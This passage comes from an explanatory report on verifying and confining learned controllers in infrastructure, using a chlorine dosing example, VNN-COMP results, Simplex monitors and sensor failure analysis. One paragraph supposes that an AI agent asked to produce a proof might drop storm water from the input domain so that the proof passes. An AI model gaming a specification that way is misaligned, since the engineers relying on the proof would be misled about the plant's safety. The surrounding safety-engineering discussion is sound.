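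The proof then splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is zero or positive, the second term is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. If the engineer had asked for a proof that y never exceeds 0.9, a search would have found a counterexample such as x = 1, where y = 1. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

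Splitting quickly becomes expensive. A unit needs a split only if its input can be either positive or negative within the set, but 300 such units could produce 2^300 cases, or about 2×10^90. Verifiers avoid most of them by using better bounds. A common method encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

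y ≤ (1 + x)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without a split. The lines do better than the intervals because they still contain x, which cancels when the terms are added. The best current tools combine lines with splits, and they drop each case as soon as its bounds settle it. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown", which is not evidence either way.

Decision trees, which K-water uses for some of its models, need a different check. A single tree sorts the readings into boxes and gives one dose for each, so an engineer can find the largest possible dose by listing the boxes. The problem of loose bounds returns when a model adds up many trees, because the largest outputs of different trees may belong to readings that can't occur together.

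### What the tools can prove

The main public comparison of verifiers is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on the 3,373 problems of the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (93.8 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds a problem for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

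| Task | Parameters per network | Average time allowed | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Power grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 |
| Image recognition, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
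| Image recognition, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone doesn't predict how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but harder to verify, partly because the designers of the transformer benchmark removed the easy cases, and partly because transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks.

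A year earlier, the same tool solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95.4 percent, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The share was lower in 2026 because the problems were harder. On the 16 problem families that appeared in both main tracks, the winner's share rose from 95.4 to 96.5 percent. On the eight families new to the main track, it was 83 percent.

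ACAS Xu is the closest match to the dosing controller. Its networks have 300 units and take five inputs, as the controller does. The original proofs for these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winner often needed only about two seconds. A supplier who says a controller of this size is too complex to verify should have to explain why.

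Formal verification still can't handle much larger models. Relying on the 2023 competition, the National Academies judged that verification was orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and that existing methods could not scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models. The later results don't overturn either judgement.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in 2026, compared with three of seven in 2025. One new tool, Agate, made 955 of the errors, many of them because of a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, while the winning tool made one. The organisers count false proofs together with invalid or missing counterexamples, although a false proof can put a dangerous controller into service and an invalid counterexample only wastes an engineer's afternoon.

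The count probably misses some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2025, the tool NNV received credit for proving 190 of the 200 properties in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received credit for finding counterexamples to 29 of the same 200. The two must have contradicted each other on at least 19 properties, but the table of results shows no penalty for either. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the competition with a tolerance of one millionth for rounding, NNV's total proofs fell by 19. NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

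In the 2026 results, a tool called ACT was credited with proving all 200 vision transformer properties, while the winner proved 123. ACT may have a better method, or it may be unsound. The benchmark's designers removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

An owner who relies on a proof about the controller should therefore have the proof repeated with a second verifier that shares no code with the first. Choosing the second verifier takes some care, because several tools build on the winner's methods or its software library, and a fault in either could affect all of them.

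### Training a network so that it can be verified

Verification is easier if engineers plan for it during training. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) tried this on the problem of choosing generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping voltages, line currents and generator output within limits. Grid operators solve this problem constantly, and exact calculation is slow. A network that predicts the voltage at every bus (a connection point on the grid) gave an answer 6,780 to 60,397 times faster, with a generating cost within about 4 percent of the exact solution.

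Ordinary training penalises a network for breaking limits in the recorded examples. The researchers added a penalty for the worst violation possible at any demand between 60 and 100 percent of the nominal level. After the first 50 rounds of training, they repeatedly calculated quick linear bounds on that worst case and adjusted the network to reduce them.

They then measured the result with the full α,β-CROWN tool, which gives only yes-or-no results. To get a number, they had it check whether the violation always stays below a threshold. They lowered the threshold after each proof and raised it after each counterexample or timeout, halving the remaining range each time. The final figure is a proved upper bound, and the real worst case may be much lower.

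The table shows violations of the voltage limits, in units where 1 is the grid's normal voltage. The researchers used 5,000 test cases for each grid.

| Grid | Ordinary training: worst in tests | Ordinary training: proved ceiling | With added penalty: worst in tests | With added penalty: proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
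| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

On the largest grid, the added penalty slightly increased the worst voltage error found in tests but reduced the proved upper bound by a factor of about 150. It narrowed the range known to contain the true worst case from between 0.01 and 53 to between 0.05 and 0.35. An error of 0.35 would still be intolerable on a real grid, and Giraud and colleagues accept that the bound may need to fall further before widespread use. They did prove that the network for the 57-bus grid never overloads a line.

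Some of the remaining gap comes from the verifier. The ceilings stayed high even when the researchers shrank the range of demand almost to a point, where the network's output can hardly vary. The method also lengthened training for the largest grid by 42 percent and made the network worse at matching demand. Its total generation differed from total demand by 1.3 percent for active power and 2.5 percent for reactive power, both above the study's acceptable limit of 1 percent.

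The researchers also tested a smaller network that predicts only the generators' settings and leaves a conventional program to calculate the rest of the grid. On the 118-bus grid, they proved that this network never breaks the voltage limits at the generators, but some of its settings overloaded lines in the tests. The proof couldn't rule this out because line currents come from the conventional program, which works by repeated approximation and couldn't be analysed by the verifier.

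### From the network to the water

A proof about the controller's output is only part of a proof about the water. Daggitt (2025) divides the whole argument into separate proofs about the network, the environment, and the conversion between physical quantities and the network's numbers. At the works, the conversion includes scaling the sensor signals and turning the output into a pump speed. A mistake there, such as giving a flow in litres when the network expects gallons, would invalidate the whole argument even if the proof about the network were correct.

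The environment part needs a model of the plant. Suppose the residual must stay between 0.5 and 2.0 milligrams per litre, and engineers have a written formula that estimates how much chlorine the water will use up. They assume that the true demand is always within 0.4 of the estimate. A verifier then proves that the controller always sets a dose between 0.9 and 1.6 above the estimate. Since the residual is the dose minus the demand, it must lie between

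0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0,

which is exactly the required band.

If a storm brings water whose demand is 1.2 above the estimate, even the highest dose that the proof allows leaves a residual of 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, which is too low. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the assumption about demand was wrong. Engineers who trust the formula enough to base a proof on it could also use it to set the dose directly. The learned controller is therefore worth having only if it does something extra, such as saving chemicals through its choice of dose within the permitted range.

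A realistic proof also has to account for time, because each dose affects later readings. The usual solution is to find a set of safe states and prove that if the plant starts a step inside the set, it also ends the step there. Repeating the argument covers every later step. One group of VNN-COMP problems has this form, with networks that combine a controller, a safety condition and the equations of the controlled system. The 2026 winner solved all 12, but these systems have only two to six variables.

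Sometimes the model of the plant is a learned approximation. Another group of VNN-COMP problems concerns whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. To make verification easier, the designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a neural network trained to imitate them. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, but the proofs apply only to this approximate model. To extend them to a real drone, engineers would also need to prove a limit on how much its motion can differ from the model's.

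### When the specification is wrong or missing

A verifier can prove only the property that someone wrote down. "The pump rate stays below a fixed maximum" is easy to state and prove, but a controller that never adds chlorine satisfies it. Engineers could add a minimum dose and a rule that the dose must not fall when the water gets dirtier and nothing else changes. Aerospace engineers use rules of this kind in a VNN-COMP benchmark for networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. Each rule excludes some bad controllers, but proving that a controller follows every rule does not prove that the list of rules is complete. Engineers have to use the hazard analysis to show that nothing important is missing. The 737 MAX accidents showed that software can meet a requirement that is itself dangerous.

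For some tasks, as with Goodloe's bird pictures, nobody can write down the property to be proved. A railway might want a camera system that always detects a pedestrian on the track, but to state this formally, someone would have to define which of all possible pixel arrays show a pedestrian.

Researchers usually prove a limited property called local robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of one labelled picture alters the network's answer. This is useful against an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image, but the proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it. The permitted changes can also be very small. In one VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots, the limit on camera movement is as low as a hundredth of a millimetre.

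Training a network to be robust also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that one network, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, labelled 83.5 percent of the test pictures correctly. The verifier could prove robustness for only 66 percent, even with changes limited to less than 1 percent of the brightness range.

The National Academies point out that the changes that matter most in practice, such as a change in the weather, often can't be described as simple changes to pixels. They see promise in training a second network to generate realistic changes, then verifying the original network against everything the generator can produce. VNN-COMP includes a small version of this, in which the generator slants handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 problems in 2026. But the generator then becomes part of the specification, so the proof doesn't cover freezing fog if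 the generator can't produce realistic images of it.

The controller is a much better candidate for formal proof than the camera, because its required result is easy to state. The main difficulty for the controller is the river's chemistry.

### Sensors, rounding and the proof itself

Even a correct specification applies to the sensor readings, not directly to the water, so the controller may respond to a false reading exactly as the proof requires and still overdose the town. Engineers can account for ordinary measurement error by widening the input set, but this doesn't work for a stuck sensor because the true residual could be anything.

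The arithmetic on the plant's computer may also differ from the arithmetic in the proof. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves the number unchanged, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add a network's terms in different orders and get slightly different outputs. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not another.

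For the 2026 competition, the organisers fixed the software versions used to check counterexamples and stopped relaxing the limits on inputs. They acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable but can't settle them for every machine. Engineers can deal with this in practice by leaving a margin. If the pump becomes dangerous at 80 percent of full speed, they should prove that it never exceeds 75 percent, so that rounding differences in the sixth decimal place don't matter.

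A successful proof is also harder to check than a counterexample. Running the network once confirms a counterexample, but most verifiers report a successful proof as a single word, so the user has to trust the verifier. Some researchers are building tools that also write out the reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues describe making such output compulsory as a longer-term goal for the competition.

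Suppose that 0.06 of the 0.1 dangerous failures a year from the controller at the works come from bad doses for readings inside D, and the other 0.04 come from false readings and unfamiliar water, which the proof doesn't cover. A perfect proof would remove the 0.06, but the remaining 0.04 would still be 200 times the limit of 2×10^-4 that applies without the shut-off. The works would therefore still need the shut-off, though it would have fewer failures to catch.

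### Should operators insist on a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro made one of the strongest cases for proof in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that a capable enough AI, or a person using one, can find weaknesses that testers missed, but that nobody can find an exception to a valid theorem. They propose having an AI search for the proof and checking it with a short program that people understand, so that nobody has to trust the AI.

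*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a weaker guarantee than its title might suggest. The guarantee holds only within a stated model of the world, and it can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. An operator could therefore accept a proof that the controller causes an overdose less often than the tolerable frequency, provided the river model includes believable probabilities for storms and sensor faults.

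The argument about attackers is strong for infrastructure. A failure rate from testing applies only if the turbidity readings aren't chosen to exploit the controller's weaknesses. An intruder who can alter the reading will look for the value that produces the worst dose, however rarely that value occurs in nature. A proof over all of D guarantees a limit on the dose for every value the intruder could choose within the normal range.

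Critics reply that a theorem is about symbols, not the physical world where harm happens. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that nobody can model the most worrying threats in enough detail, or measure the starting conditions precisely enough, for a proof to give the promised certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues already say that their guarantees depend on a model. The two sides disagree about how often a good enough model will exist.

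How much a formal proof can guarantee about infrastructure depends on how well engineers can model the system and its surroundings. They know the equations of an electrical grid very well, but even there the best proven upper bounds are still too high for routine use. They know less about how a particular river consumes chlorine, and they have no equations for what a camera may see beside a railway line. Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 in *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) and found persistent problems with large models and limited validation in real use.

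A rule that no learned component may run without a proof for the whole plant would therefore ban nearly all of them, and most conventional control systems don't meet that standard either. Demanding proof of a few simple properties is much more reasonable. For a controller with five inputs, proving the highest and lowest doses it can give should be easy. Engineers can get part of that benefit with even less work by adding a line of ordinary code that caps the output at the maximum, or by proving that a simple monitor is correct instead of the network.

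### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Cost has long been a practical objection to formal proof, which required a great deal of time from rare experts. That cost is falling quickly because AI systems can now write proofs of hard theorems that a proof checker, such as Lean, can confirm step by step. The checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it rejects an AI's faulty proof unless the checker itself has a fault.

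AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create vibecheck in two months. The tool came second in VNN-COMP 2026, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and it doesn't appear in the organisers' list of tools with wrong answers. That is impressive for a program largely not written by hand, but it doesn't show that the code is free of faults.

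Existing tools are also getting easier to use. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes an add-on that lets AI agents choose and run more than 60 verifiers for ordinary program code and interpret the results. A small water company could use something like this to check the short program in its shut-off. When engineers retrain the controller, its operating record loses much of its value, but if verification takes little work, they can repeat it on the new version the same day.

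Even with cheaper labour, computing would still limit what engineers can prove. Proof assistants such as Lean suit arguments about the environment, but they can't easily hold a large network. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing the network down may crash the program, since even networks that researchers call small can have tens of millions of parameters. Engineers therefore need a specialised verifier for the network and a proof assistant for the rest, and they must make sure both use the same property. The dosing controller might be small enough to avoid the crash, but the number of possible splits would still grow exponentially with its size.

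AI also can't determine which theorem is the right one to prove. A proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, however useless the assumptions are. If someone mistakenly defines D as all readings with a flow above 100 and below 50, no reading qualifies, and every controller satisfies every property on D. A less obvious mistake would be to leave storm water out of D because the proof kept failing there. An AI agent asked to produce a proof might make the same change, and the checker would accept the proof.

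People who understand the plant therefore have to read the specification, even if they never read the proof. They can also test it by running the verifier on obviously bad controllers, such as one that never doses, one that always runs the pump at full speed and one that halves the dose in dirty water. If any of these passes, the specification needs more work before a proof about the real controller means much.

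## Limiting the harm a learned component can do

The works can also run the learned controller without a full proof and limit the harm it does when it is wrong. Engineers usually do this with the Simplex architecture, which adds a runtime monitor, a fallback controller and a switch. The learned controller calculates a dose, and the monitor checks it against written rules. If the dose passes, the switch sends it to the pump. If it fails, the switch sends the dose from the fallback instead, a simpler controller that engineers understand better. At the works, the fallback would be a conventional flow-proportional controller. The shut-off would stay in place as a backup to both controllers.

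*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can be as complex as its developers like, but it controls the plant only while the monitor's conditions hold. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) adds that making the learned controller more complex doesn't make the monitor harder to verify, and that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again after retraining the controller.

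### When the fallback has to take over

Switching when the residual leaves the band would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. If the car is at distance d from the wall and can slow down at a rate a, its speed v is safe only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) states the general condition that the monitor must switch to the fallback while the plant is still in a recoverable state. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the plant within the limits from then on. To switch in time, engineers shrink the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the plant can change and how long the monitor waits between checks.

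At the works, the residual has to stay between 0.5 and 2.0 milligrams per litre. Suppose the contact tank mixes well and holds half an hour of flow. If the tank starts at a residual of c0 and the incoming water brings a residual of u, the tank's residual after t minutes is

c = u + (c0 − u) × e^(−t/30).

Up to ten minutes can pass between a change in the tank and a correction by the fallback, with up to five until the next check and five for the sensor and pump to respond. The monitor must allow for the most harm the learned controller could do in that time. The table shows when the monitor must switch to the fallback, assuming that the fallback always keeps the incoming water inside the band.

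| Highest residual the incoming water can bring | Range in which the learned controller may keep control |
|---|---|
| 20 mg/L (pump at full speed) | None |
| 4 mg/L | 0.70 to 1.20 mg/L |
| 3 mg/L | 0.70 to 1.60 mg/L |

The design doesn't work without a limit on the pump, because ten minutes at full speed would raise the chlorine level to 5.7 even in a tank that started with none. The lower threshold of 0.70 assumes that the controller stops dosing completely. It should be somewhat higher in practice, since untreated water also uses up chlorine in the tank.

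Engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance, as here, or have the monitor simulate the fallback at every step. In the simulation method that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor predicts where the proposed action would take the plant and simulates the fallback from there. It accepts the action only if the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a small region already known to be safe. Simulation suits complicated plants, but the forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

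The simulation can remove the need to prove the fallback safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that their system stays safe when the fallback is itself a neural network that sometimes gives unsafe commands. In this kind of design, the monitor checks each recovery plan before relying on it. If a new plan fails, the plant follows the last one that passed.

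The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s since 2014. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take in one recovery manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up at 5 g, and takes over when that path, plus a buffer, would meet the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, cockpit warnings and two radio calls from the instructor had no effect. The system took over as the instructor called a third time, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It was overriding a human pilot, but the method would be the same for a neural network.

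### Limiting the output without replacing it

The simplest limit on the output is a fixed maximum dose, but the right maximum is hard to choose. Suppose clear river water uses up 1 milligram of chlorine per litre and storm water uses up 3.5. A maximum dose of 5 leaves a sensible residual of 1.5 in a storm, but in clear water it allows 4, the middle row of the table. A limit that moves with the estimated demand can be tighter, but it fails if the estimate is wrong. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) applies moving limits to water pumps. At each step, the method calculates which pump settings are safe and confines the learned controller to those. The paper proves that the safety limits hold within its model, and finds that stricter safety requirements reduce the savings in energy and emissions.

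A control barrier function tightens the limit gradually as the plant approaches danger. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. For overdoses at the works, it could be h = 2.0 − c, where c is the residual. They then require that h never fall faster than a fixed multiple of its own value:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The nearer the plant is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses. In the mixed tank, the residual changes by (u − c)/30 a minute. With α set to 1/15 per minute, the rule becomes

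u ≤ 4 − c.

When the residual is 1.0, the limit for the incoming water is 3.0. The limit falls to 2.2 at a residual of 1.8 and to 2.0 at a residual of 2.0. If the learned controller's dose would exceed the limit, a filter replaces it with the closest dose that satisfies the rule. This version assumes current readings, so a real filter would need an extra margin for the ten-minute delay.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related filter on a modified F-16. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

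command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

The weight λ is close to 0 far from the limit and rises to 1 at the limit. In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, trying to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace. The g-force briefly exceeded its limit of 4 by fractions of a g, because the filter's model of the aircraft's actuators is simpler than their actual behavior. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

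These are impressive results for a full-size aircraft, although the filter supervised a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Even if the fourteen successes were a random sample of dangerous situations, they would only rule out a failure rate above about 19 percent. Singletary heads a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

A barrier function can fail completely if its model is wrong. *RAYA* (2026) tested controllers on a small drone in the airflow from two fans. Each controller made five flights with altered aerodynamics and five with a loss of motor power, and no controller had a model of the fault. The controller with a barrier function completed none of its ten missions. One that used a neural network to estimate where recovery was still possible completed all ten, although it touched the floor once. This result is awkward for an assessor because the safeguard that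 worked best contained a learned component.

A limit on the dose also can't correct a bad instruction from a higher level of control, so each level that can issue a harmful command needs its own check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that safety checks on a car's basic controls were not enough to keep it on its mission when higher-level software issued faulty commands. Similarly, if a learned scheduler at the works set the wrong target for the residual, a monitor that kept the residual close to that target would only enforce the mistake.

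### Handing control back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. A water works would usually want the learned controller back after the storm. But if it returned as soon as the residual fell below 1.60, the two controllers might swap places every few minutes. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators. A stricter condition for returning, such as a full hour with the residual between 0.9 and 1.4, prevents it.

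Learned controllers that use past readings may also perform badly after an interruption, because their memory then includes events they didn't cause. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), safety overrides made a standard drone controller with memory fail about 47 percent of the missions it would otherwise have completed. Controllers designed for interruptions failed 24 to 38 percent. Tests of the dosing controller should therefore include the hours after it regains control.

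### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

The monitor's thresholds depend on a model of the tank and a working fallback, and both may fail outside the operating domain. The simplest way to detect when the system has left that domain is to write the domain as a list of measurable limits and compare each reading with them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace the conditions that could cause it. They then give each condition a unit and a range, such as visibility in metres or rain in centimetres an hour.

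Separate limits on each input can miss unusual combinations. At the works, very cold water and very cloudy water may each be within range even if no record contains both. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits by fitting decision trees to simulated drives, which can capture combinations, but someone has to check the resulting rules. One of them allows fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres (in the units they give) and forbids it when visibility is better, which looks like an accident of the simulations.

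Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee about a model's errors, whatever kind of model it is. Suppose the monitor predicts the residual half an hour ahead. Engineers set aside n past cases that they didn't use for training, known as calibration cases, and measure the prediction error in each. They choose an acceptable miss rate α and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If q is the k-th smallest error, the coverage statement is

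P(the new residual is within q of its prediction) ≥ 1 − α.

This follows from one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the new case could equally well have appeared anywhere among the calibration cases. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so its chance of being among the k smallest is at least k ÷ (n + 1). With 999 calibration cases and a 5 percent miss rate, q is the 950th smallest error. If q is 0.3, the monitor should accept a dose only when the predicted residual is between 0.8 and 1.7, so that the whole interval fits inside the band.

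The guarantee holds on average over all conditions, so the intervals could be wrong for an entire storm and still be right 95 percent of the time overall. Engineers could calibrate on storms alone, but a 95 percent interval needs at least 19 cases. Readings from the same storm are too similar to count separately, so with one severe storm a year, collecting enough cases would take 19 years.

Exchangeability also fails if the river or the plant changes, so after a chemical spill or a new filter, the works can no longer rely on the stated 95 percent. The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that this data should match the data the component will receive in use as closely as possible.

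Novelty detectors are meant to recognise such changes by comparing new inputs with the training data. The National Academies explain that even good detectors miss some cases because a neural network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. If a new input differs from the training data in a way that never varied there, the network may represent it as ordinary, and the detector will then miss it. More varied training data help, but nobody can know that they cover every kind of difference.

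The detector at the works may miss a problem that its inputs don't show. Ammonia from a farm spill, for example, uses up chlorine but may barely change the flow, temperature, acidity or turbidity. The first sign would be a chlorine residual lower than the model predicted. The monitor should therefore also compare each prediction with the later measurement and switch to the fallback when they disagree, although by then some of the affected water will already be in the tank.

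A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. If it wrongly rejects one reading in 1,000, the works will switch to the fallback about 105 times a year, while the controller fails dangerously once every ten years. That rate may be acceptable for the fallback, which continues to treat the water, but it would be intolerable for the shut-off.

### One sensor behind every safeguard

The monitor, the fallback, the operator and the shut-off would all use the same residual sensor. If it reads too low, the controller adds too much chlorine and no part of the automatic system detects the error. This is a common-cause failure, and it undermines the multiplication used to set the shut-off's target, which assumes that failures are independent.

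Suppose a false sensor reading causes 5 percent of the controller's 0.1 dangerous failures a year. The shut-off never responds to these, because it sees the same false reading. If the operator still catches nine in ten, perhaps by testing water samples by hand, the sensor causes overdoses at a rate of

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5×10^-4 a year.

The other 95 percent of failures add

0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 2×10^-3 = 1.9×10^-5 a year.

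The total is about 5×10^-4 a year, roughly 25 times the tolerable frequency of 2×10^-5. The assumption about the operator is also generous. If the operator relies on the screen, the sensor alone causes an overdose once in 200 years, which is 250 times the tolerable frequency.

A better shut-off would hardly help, because even a perfect one would leave the 5×10^-4 unchanged. A Simplex monitor that uses the same sensor wouldn't help either. Even with a shut-off ten times more reliable than its target, the sensor could be allowed to cause no more than about 0.2 percent of the controller's dangerous failures. It would be hard to justify claiming such a small share, since the IEC 61508 scoring method for the share of failures that duplicate sensors have in common generally gives 1 to 10 percent.

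The obvious remedy is to give the shut-off its own sensor. If one in 100 of the dangerous faults in the controller's sensor also affects the new one, the contribution from shared faults falls to 5×10^-6 a year. The shut-off's target then tightens from 2×10^-3 to 1.5×10^-3 failures per demand, which is still within SIL 2. To justify the one-in-100 figure, the works should choose a sensor that measures chlorine by a different method and has its own sample line and power supply. A different technician should calibrate it on a different day, because one person can easily make the same mistake on both sensors.

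The works can also limit the dose using the flow meter, which doesn't depend on the residual. The shut-off should be separate from the control network too. An intruder who could change the settings of the controller, the monitor and the shut-off through one connection would defeat all three. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance can itself give attackers more ways in, since it adds hardware and software to the plant.

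### The operator as a safeguard

The example assumes that the operator catches nine failures in ten. That rate may be reasonable for an alert person with a clear alarm and plenty of time, but it is probably too high for someone watching a controller that almost never fails. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. When a computerised aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid on the same events.

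Students in a laboratory aren't trained operators, but if the operator at the works caught only 59 percent of failures, the shut-off would have to act 0.041 times a year. Its target would then tighten to about 4.9×10^-4 failures per demand, which is SIL 3.

Alarms help only if the operator can pick out the important one. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994. A storm at the works could also set off many alarms just as the controller begins to fail. The dosing alarm should therefore have a distinct sound and a single written response.

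Evidence on lost skill is more mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and aircraft handling had held up fairly well, but they had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, an operator may remember how to run the dosing pump by hand but no longer know what dose dirty water needs. Practice sessions should therefore include choosing the dose as well as setting the pump.

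The operator also needs enough time to respond. Suppose people start to be harmed at a residual of 10 milligrams per litre. With the pump at full speed, the tank would rise from 2 to 10 in about 18 minutes. Operators at K-water once needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change, which would be too late here. If a working dose limit keeps the incoming water at or below 4, the tank can't reach 10. In this example, the dose limit protects people more than a faster operator would.

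Overriding a controller can also cause failures. In one experiment in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, a person took over the drone once per flight, either to avoid a collision or to turn it towards its destination. The standard controller then failed about 65 percent of the missions it would otherwise have completed.

### Does confinement remove the need for trust?

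Bloomfield and Rushby favour confinement. The argument for it is that a plant's safety should depend on parts that engineers can analyse. Hobbs and colleagues state mathematically that if the monitor and fallback are correct, and the model of the plant is accurate, the plant stays safe whatever the main controller does. Developers can then retrain or replace the learned component freely, and nobody has to explain how it reaches its decisions.

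At the works, confining the controller reduces the need to trust it but doesn't remove that need. With the shut-off in place, the owner needs 30 controller-years of failure-free operation instead of 15,000. The owner still has to collect that evidence, because a controller that fails more often puts more demands on the safeguards.

A safeguard also doesn't make a poor controller effective. On one of the missions in *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without a safety shield and in 19 or 20 with one, so almost half the attempts still failed. A drone can fail a mission without causing danger, but disinfecting water is itself a safety task, so a dosing controller that the monitor constantly overrides offers little benefit.

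Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller can meet the requirements, so a plant with a good fallback needs a reason beyond meeting the requirements to use a learned controller, usually efficiency. For example, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent from learned cooling control at two real facilities. Even so, *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which proposes a way to choose between a learned controller and a conventional fallback, reports that controllers that learn by trial and error are rare in industry and attributes this to the lack of certification.

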